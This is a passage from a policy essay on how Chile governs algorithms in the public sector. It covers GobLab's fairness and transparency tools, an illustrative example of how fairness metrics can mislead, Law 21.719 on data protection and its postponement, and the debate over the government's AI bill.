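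The lab's most technical tool measures bias and statistical fairness. It was used in a pilot with the Social Security Institute, which pays pensions and other benefits. People fail to collect about 1% of the institute's monthly payments, and the money can lapse, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Gobierno publica circular que fomenta uso responsable de herramientas de inteligencia artificial* (2023). The institute built a model that predicts from people's past behaviour who is likely not to collect, so that staff can contact them in time.

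Suppose the institute tests such a model on two groups of 1,000 people, perhaps one urban and one rural. The numbers here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will not collect | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged correctly | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged by mistake | 70 | 100 |
| Missed | 20 | 50 |
| Share of non-collectors missed | 20% | 50% |

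The model misses half of the people in group B who need a call but only a fifth of those in group A. By two measures it still treats the groups equally, because it flags 15% of each. The statistical parity difference, a common measure, subtracts one group's flagging rate from the other's, which gives zero. The disparate impact ratio divides one rate by the other, which gives 1, a perfect score.

The institute could lower the threshold for group B and flag more people. If it had to flag 250 people there to find 80 of the 100, the share missed would be 20% in both groups, but the flagging rates would be 15% and 25%, and their ratio would fall to 0.6. Better data on group B might close both gaps. Until it has such data, the institute itself, rather than the software, has to decide which gap matters more.

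The right measure depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Here a wrong flag leads to an unnecessary phone call, while a missed person may lose a benefit, so the share of people missed should count most. In the National Health Fund's fraud model, a wrong flag could send inspectors to an honest clinic, so the fund should look closely at how often it wrongly flags different kinds of provider. An agency should also choose its measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever one looks best.

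Kaye names two metrics that SUSESO used to evaluate its models, the statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio. Both compare only how often a model gives a certain result between groups, so a model as lopsided as the invented model would pass. SUSESO may well have used other measures too, since Kaye gives these two as examples.

Moya worried that a fairness score showing little risk of bias can strengthen the case for letting the model decide alone, and that good average performance might hide serious harm to a few people. He wants models to support a human decision, especially when someone's livelihood depends on it. His concern is a good reason to publish the errors alongside the score, but not to stop measuring, because an agency would then know even less about whom it is harming.

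### Which tools agencies use

The second phase, funded by ANID from July 2023, aimed to bring the methods together on a free, open-source platform in Spanish. In June 2024 the lab presented the transparency sheet and the fairness tool to public officials. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, told them that two bills then before Congress would turn such ethical requirements into legal ones, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*. Agencies could volunteer systems in development or already running, whether their own staff or a supplier managed them.

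The platform had three tools by February 2026, after the impact assessment was added. A successor project, due to run from November 2025 to November 2027, is meant to extend them and has generative AI in its title. Covering generative AI will probably require new kinds of test, because the comparisons above suit a model that flags or ranks people and make little sense for one that writes text.

It is harder to establish that agencies have adopted the lab's tools than that the lab has published them. The Social Security Institute, SUSESO and the Civil Service have tried some of the lab's methods, but as project partners with lab staff available to help. At SUSESO, the lab joined the weekly progress meetings for the medical leave model. These trials don't show that an agency would use the tools unprompted or keep using them after the pilot.

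The Transparency Council's recent inspection gives some reason for doubt. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo, five bodies gave incomplete answers to the Council's requests for information. Three of them, the National Health Fund, the Social Security Institute and SUSESO, had worked with GobLab on pilots or tenders. SUSESO's case is the most surprising, because Kaye reported in 2024 that both of its models had already gone through the transparency sheet. If the inspectors asked about those models, SUSESO should have had much of the answer on file.

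Evidence that decisions improved is even scarcer. José Francisco Silva, who ran the Social Security Institute's project, told the June 2024 meeting how his team and the university had checked the model for bias, but the ministry's account does not give the result. Hermosilla's slides list the assessments without their findings. Kaye describes how SUSESO evaluated its models but does not report any change in the claims it approved or refused. Open Contracting Partnership does not report whether the health fund's model caught more fraud.

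The Social Security Institute is best placed to fill this gap. It knows that about 1% of payments went uncollected, and it could publish how that share has changed since staff began calling people, with separate figures for the groups in the fairness test. To isolate the model's effect, it could compare the results of those calls with the results of the same number of calls to people chosen at random.

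## Accountability: what Hermosilla asks of Chilean law

No law obliges a Chilean agency to use GobLab's tools. On 16 October 2023, Hermosilla asked the Chamber of Deputies' committee on the future and science for legal duties that would bind reluctant organisations as well as willing ones. She based these duties on accountability, which she defined as organisations that use AI taking responsibility for its effects and answering for them. To do that, she added, they have to identify the risks to people and reduce them.

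Suppose a ministry buys a scoring system that wrongly denies families a subsidy. Under this principle, the ministry could not tell those families to seek redress from the supplier instead, though it might have its own claim against the firm. It also could not use ignorance of the errors as an excuse if it had never checked for them.

In her slides, Hermosilla doesn't specify whom the ministry would answer to, what penalty it would face or whether the families would get compensation. She does place the duty on organisations rather than on individual officials, which is probably wise. Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina say that making public employees liable may encourage "defensive administration", in which officials act mainly to avoid blame.

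### The National AI Policy

Hermosilla had already helped with a milder measure, the National AI Policy, as a member of the science ministry's expert committee. The government launched the policy on 28 October 2021. More than 200 people and organisations had expressed interest in the public consultation on the draft, held the previous summer. The policy has three parts: the talent, infrastructure and data that AI needs; its development and adoption; and its ethics, regulation and social effects. The third part's aims include algorithmic transparency, gender equity, help for workers facing automation, and regulatory certainty that respects fundamental rights.

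In a talk on the policy that year, Hermosilla illustrated the need for it with a link to a New York Times story about an arrest involving facial recognition. She also reported that, of the action plan's 184 initiatives, two were complete, 37 were under way and 36 were confirmed. The other 109, or 59%, were recommendations, which an agency could ignore, much as it can now ignore those of the Transparency Council.

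Her slides do not separate her contribution to the national AI policy from the committee's. The science ministry approved an update to the policy in April 2024, according to the decree in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025). *Política Nacional de IA Actualizada* (2025) lists her, as director of GobLab, among academics and other specialists.

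### Data protection first

Her first request to the deputies was to give priority to the reform of the data protection law, which was then before Congress. The reason she gave was that it would support the responsible use of AI. Hermosilla then listed what the reform would bring:

- a duty to disclose that automated decisions exist
- a right to object to automated decisions, including profiling, that have legal or other significant effects on a person
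- a right to an explanation, and to meaningful information about the logic of the system
- a duty to assess the impact on data protection in several kinds of case

She did not argue for each item separately, but figures elsewhere in her slides support her choice of priority. Most systems in the 2021 survey used personal data, and 76.1% belonged to "strategic products", the Chilean public management term for an agency's main services, rather than to internal support. A data protection law would not cover the 17.4% that used no personal data.

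Congress passed the reform, and Diario Oficial (2024) published it on 13 December 2024 as Law 21.719. As written, it gives Hermosilla nearly everything on the list. The Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS, 2025) notes that Article 14 ter requires organisations to publish the existence of automated decisions, the purposes of their data processing and how long they keep the data. Article 8 bis gives people the right to object, to receive an explanation and to obtain human review. The law also requires an impact assessment before any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk.

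The Chilean right, both in Hermosilla's summary and in the law, covers decisions "based on" automated processing, while the European Union's data protection regulation covers only those based "solely" on it. An organisation can try to escape the European rule by having an employee approve each result. The difference could matter a great deal for public agencies, because many public algorithms only support an official's decision, and a person refused a benefit in Chile could argue that the right still applies. However, the right to object does not apply where another law authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards, and an agency is much more likely than a shop to be able to show this.

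Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that by August the associations of large companies wanted a postponement. They argued that they lacked legal certainty because the new Personal Data Protection Agency, which should have been operating by 1 June, did not yet exist. The government proposed a one-year delay.

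Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals, thought the delay should last no more than six months. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he blamed the delay mainly on the state's lack of preparation and said it favoured organisations that had done nothing over those that had spent money on complying. Former senator Felipe Harboe suggested introducing the law in stages and keeping its substantive rules in force, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The government's bill left the law's duties unchanged and enlarged the agency's council from three members to five.

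In November Congress settled on a new start date for the data protection law, which 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives as 15 October 2027. The vote left the postponement ready to become law, and the same bill brings forward the appointment of the agency's council, as El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported. On that timetable, a family turned down by an algorithm in December 2026 will have to wait more than ten months to invoke the new rights.

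The companies had a fair point about the missing agency, since it is supposed to issue the guidance. But the state runs the public algorithms and was also responsible for setting up the agency, so accepting the delay as an excuse would let the state benefit from a delay it helped cause. Public bodies can still start early. El Mostrador's column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argues that impact assessments need not wait for the agency, and GobLab already offers a tool for assessing algorithms.

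### Tests, fairness and a commission

Hermosilla's other proposals went beyond data protection, and she gave less argument for them. She said there should be tests and reviews in sectors that already have safety regulations, but gave no reason or example. The clinical study of DART, the eye-screening system she had praised in 2021, would be an example. This proposal is probably the easiest to carry out, because those sectors already have regulators with staff and powers. It would do little for decisions about subsidies, pensions or school places, which can do serious harm when they are wrong but which no safety regulator oversees.

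Hermosilla also wanted to make measurements of statistical fairness compulsory "for any use with an impact on people". The closest she came to giving a reason was agreeing with Claudia López, a researcher at Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and at Cenia, Chile's national AI centre, that there is evidence that some AI systems systematically harm the most vulnerable groups. Hermosilla's slide cites no study for this.

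The proposal would fill a gap in the data protection law, which mostly gives rights to individuals. A rural pensioner can ask why the system overlooked her, but she cannot tell from her own case that it overlooks half of the people like her. To find that out, someone has to compare the groups. The standard tender terms required such a comparison for about a year, and only for systems that the state bought. Law 21.719 does not require it, and Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina write that Chile has no comprehensive constitutional or statutory rules on algorithmic decisions by the administration.

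As she worded it, though, the duty is too broad. Almost any system, including a shop's product recommendations, has some impact on people, so a law would need a threshold. It would also have to specify what an organisation must do after a bad result, because a duty to measure does not oblige anyone to correct what they find. And to compare groups, an agency has to know who belongs to them, which may mean holding records of ethnicity or disability, which privacy laws protect most strictly. She does not discuss in her slides how to reconcile that with her first request.

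The last proposal, also taken from López, was that the AI commission should have resources and members from several disciplines. Hermosilla probably meant a commission proposed in an AI bill that deputies had introduced earlier in 2023. She gave no reason for this proposal either, but one reason to mix disciplines is that an engineer may not know when a refusal is unlawful, and a lawyer may not be able to check a fairness test. Chile still has no AI law to create such a commission.

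Her slides on responsible AI also include algorithmic audits, but her recommendations contain no general duty to undergo one. An outside audit would be a natural part of accountability.

### The AI bill and Lincolao's case

President Gabriel Boric's government sent its own AI bill to Congress on 7 May 2024 (Poder Judicial, *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*, 2024). The principles listed in CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025) include human oversight, privacy, explainability and non-discrimination, and overlap heavily with what Hermosilla had asked for. Congress merged the government's bill with the deputies' 2023 bill. Academics criticised the merged text before the government changed. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) examined "tensions and limitations" in its design in light of Europe's experience.

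Ximena Lincolao, science minister under Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, decided to replace the bill. She called it "incongruous" and objected that it followed European legislation centred on preventing risks and prohibiting uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which it saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

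Part of Lincolao's argument is that Chile would lose out by standing aside. "We want to enable development, creation, testing and experimentation at every level," she said in Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), where she compared a country that only observes to a passenger. She told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the choice between innovation and safety is a false dilemma and that the debate should drop its tone of fear, because "fear paralyses". She accepted that AI will increase unemployment and trusted training to address it. She preferred a flexible framework law with no risk categories.

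The president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that manages relations with Congress raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One cause was a tax break that would have let technology firms write off 100% of their investments early.

The government filed the replacement text in the Senate on Friday 4 December 2026. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe a framework law that would allow people to develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It would focus strongly on the state and leave penalties to sectoral and general laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain open for debate. Lincolao said the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate". These provisions will not be binding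 unless Congress passes some version of the text.

### Where the two positions conflict

Hermosilla spoke to the deputies before Boric's bill existed, so she was not judging that text or Lincolao's. Her proposals conflict with the new course less than talk of a radical change might suggest. She did not ask the deputies for prior authorisation, bans or categories of risk, which are the features Lincolao most wants to avoid. An agency can assess a system's impact and measure its fairness without asking anyone's permission to use it. She did not oppose experiments in her slides either, and GobLab has run pilots with public agencies for years.

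Compulsory fairness measurement conflicts more plainly with experimentation "at every level", because a duty that covers any use affecting people would apply to a start-up's first trial. Lincolao's argument is strong for start-ups, since a small firm might give up before it had anything worth measuring. It is much weaker for public agencies, because a worker appealing over medical leave cannot choose another regulator, while a customer who distrusts a company's algorithm can often go elsewhere. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the government must cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Firm duties for public bodies and lighter ones for small companies would do much to achieve that.

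Hermosilla would get a good part of what she asked for if the Senate takes the focus on the state to mean impact assessments and published results, but not if it takes it to mean mainly using more AI. In an October interview with Nahuelhual (2026), *Sebastián Vallebona, Hacienda*, the finance under-secretary promised to promote "safe" AI in the state "intensively", which could fit either interpretation.

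The sharpest conflict is over timing. Hermosilla wanted data protection to come first, and the government has sought to postpone it. The new AI text makes that delay more serious because it relies on other laws for its penalties. For public algorithms that use personal data, the obvious one is Law 21.719, which will not apply until October 2027 under the new timetable.
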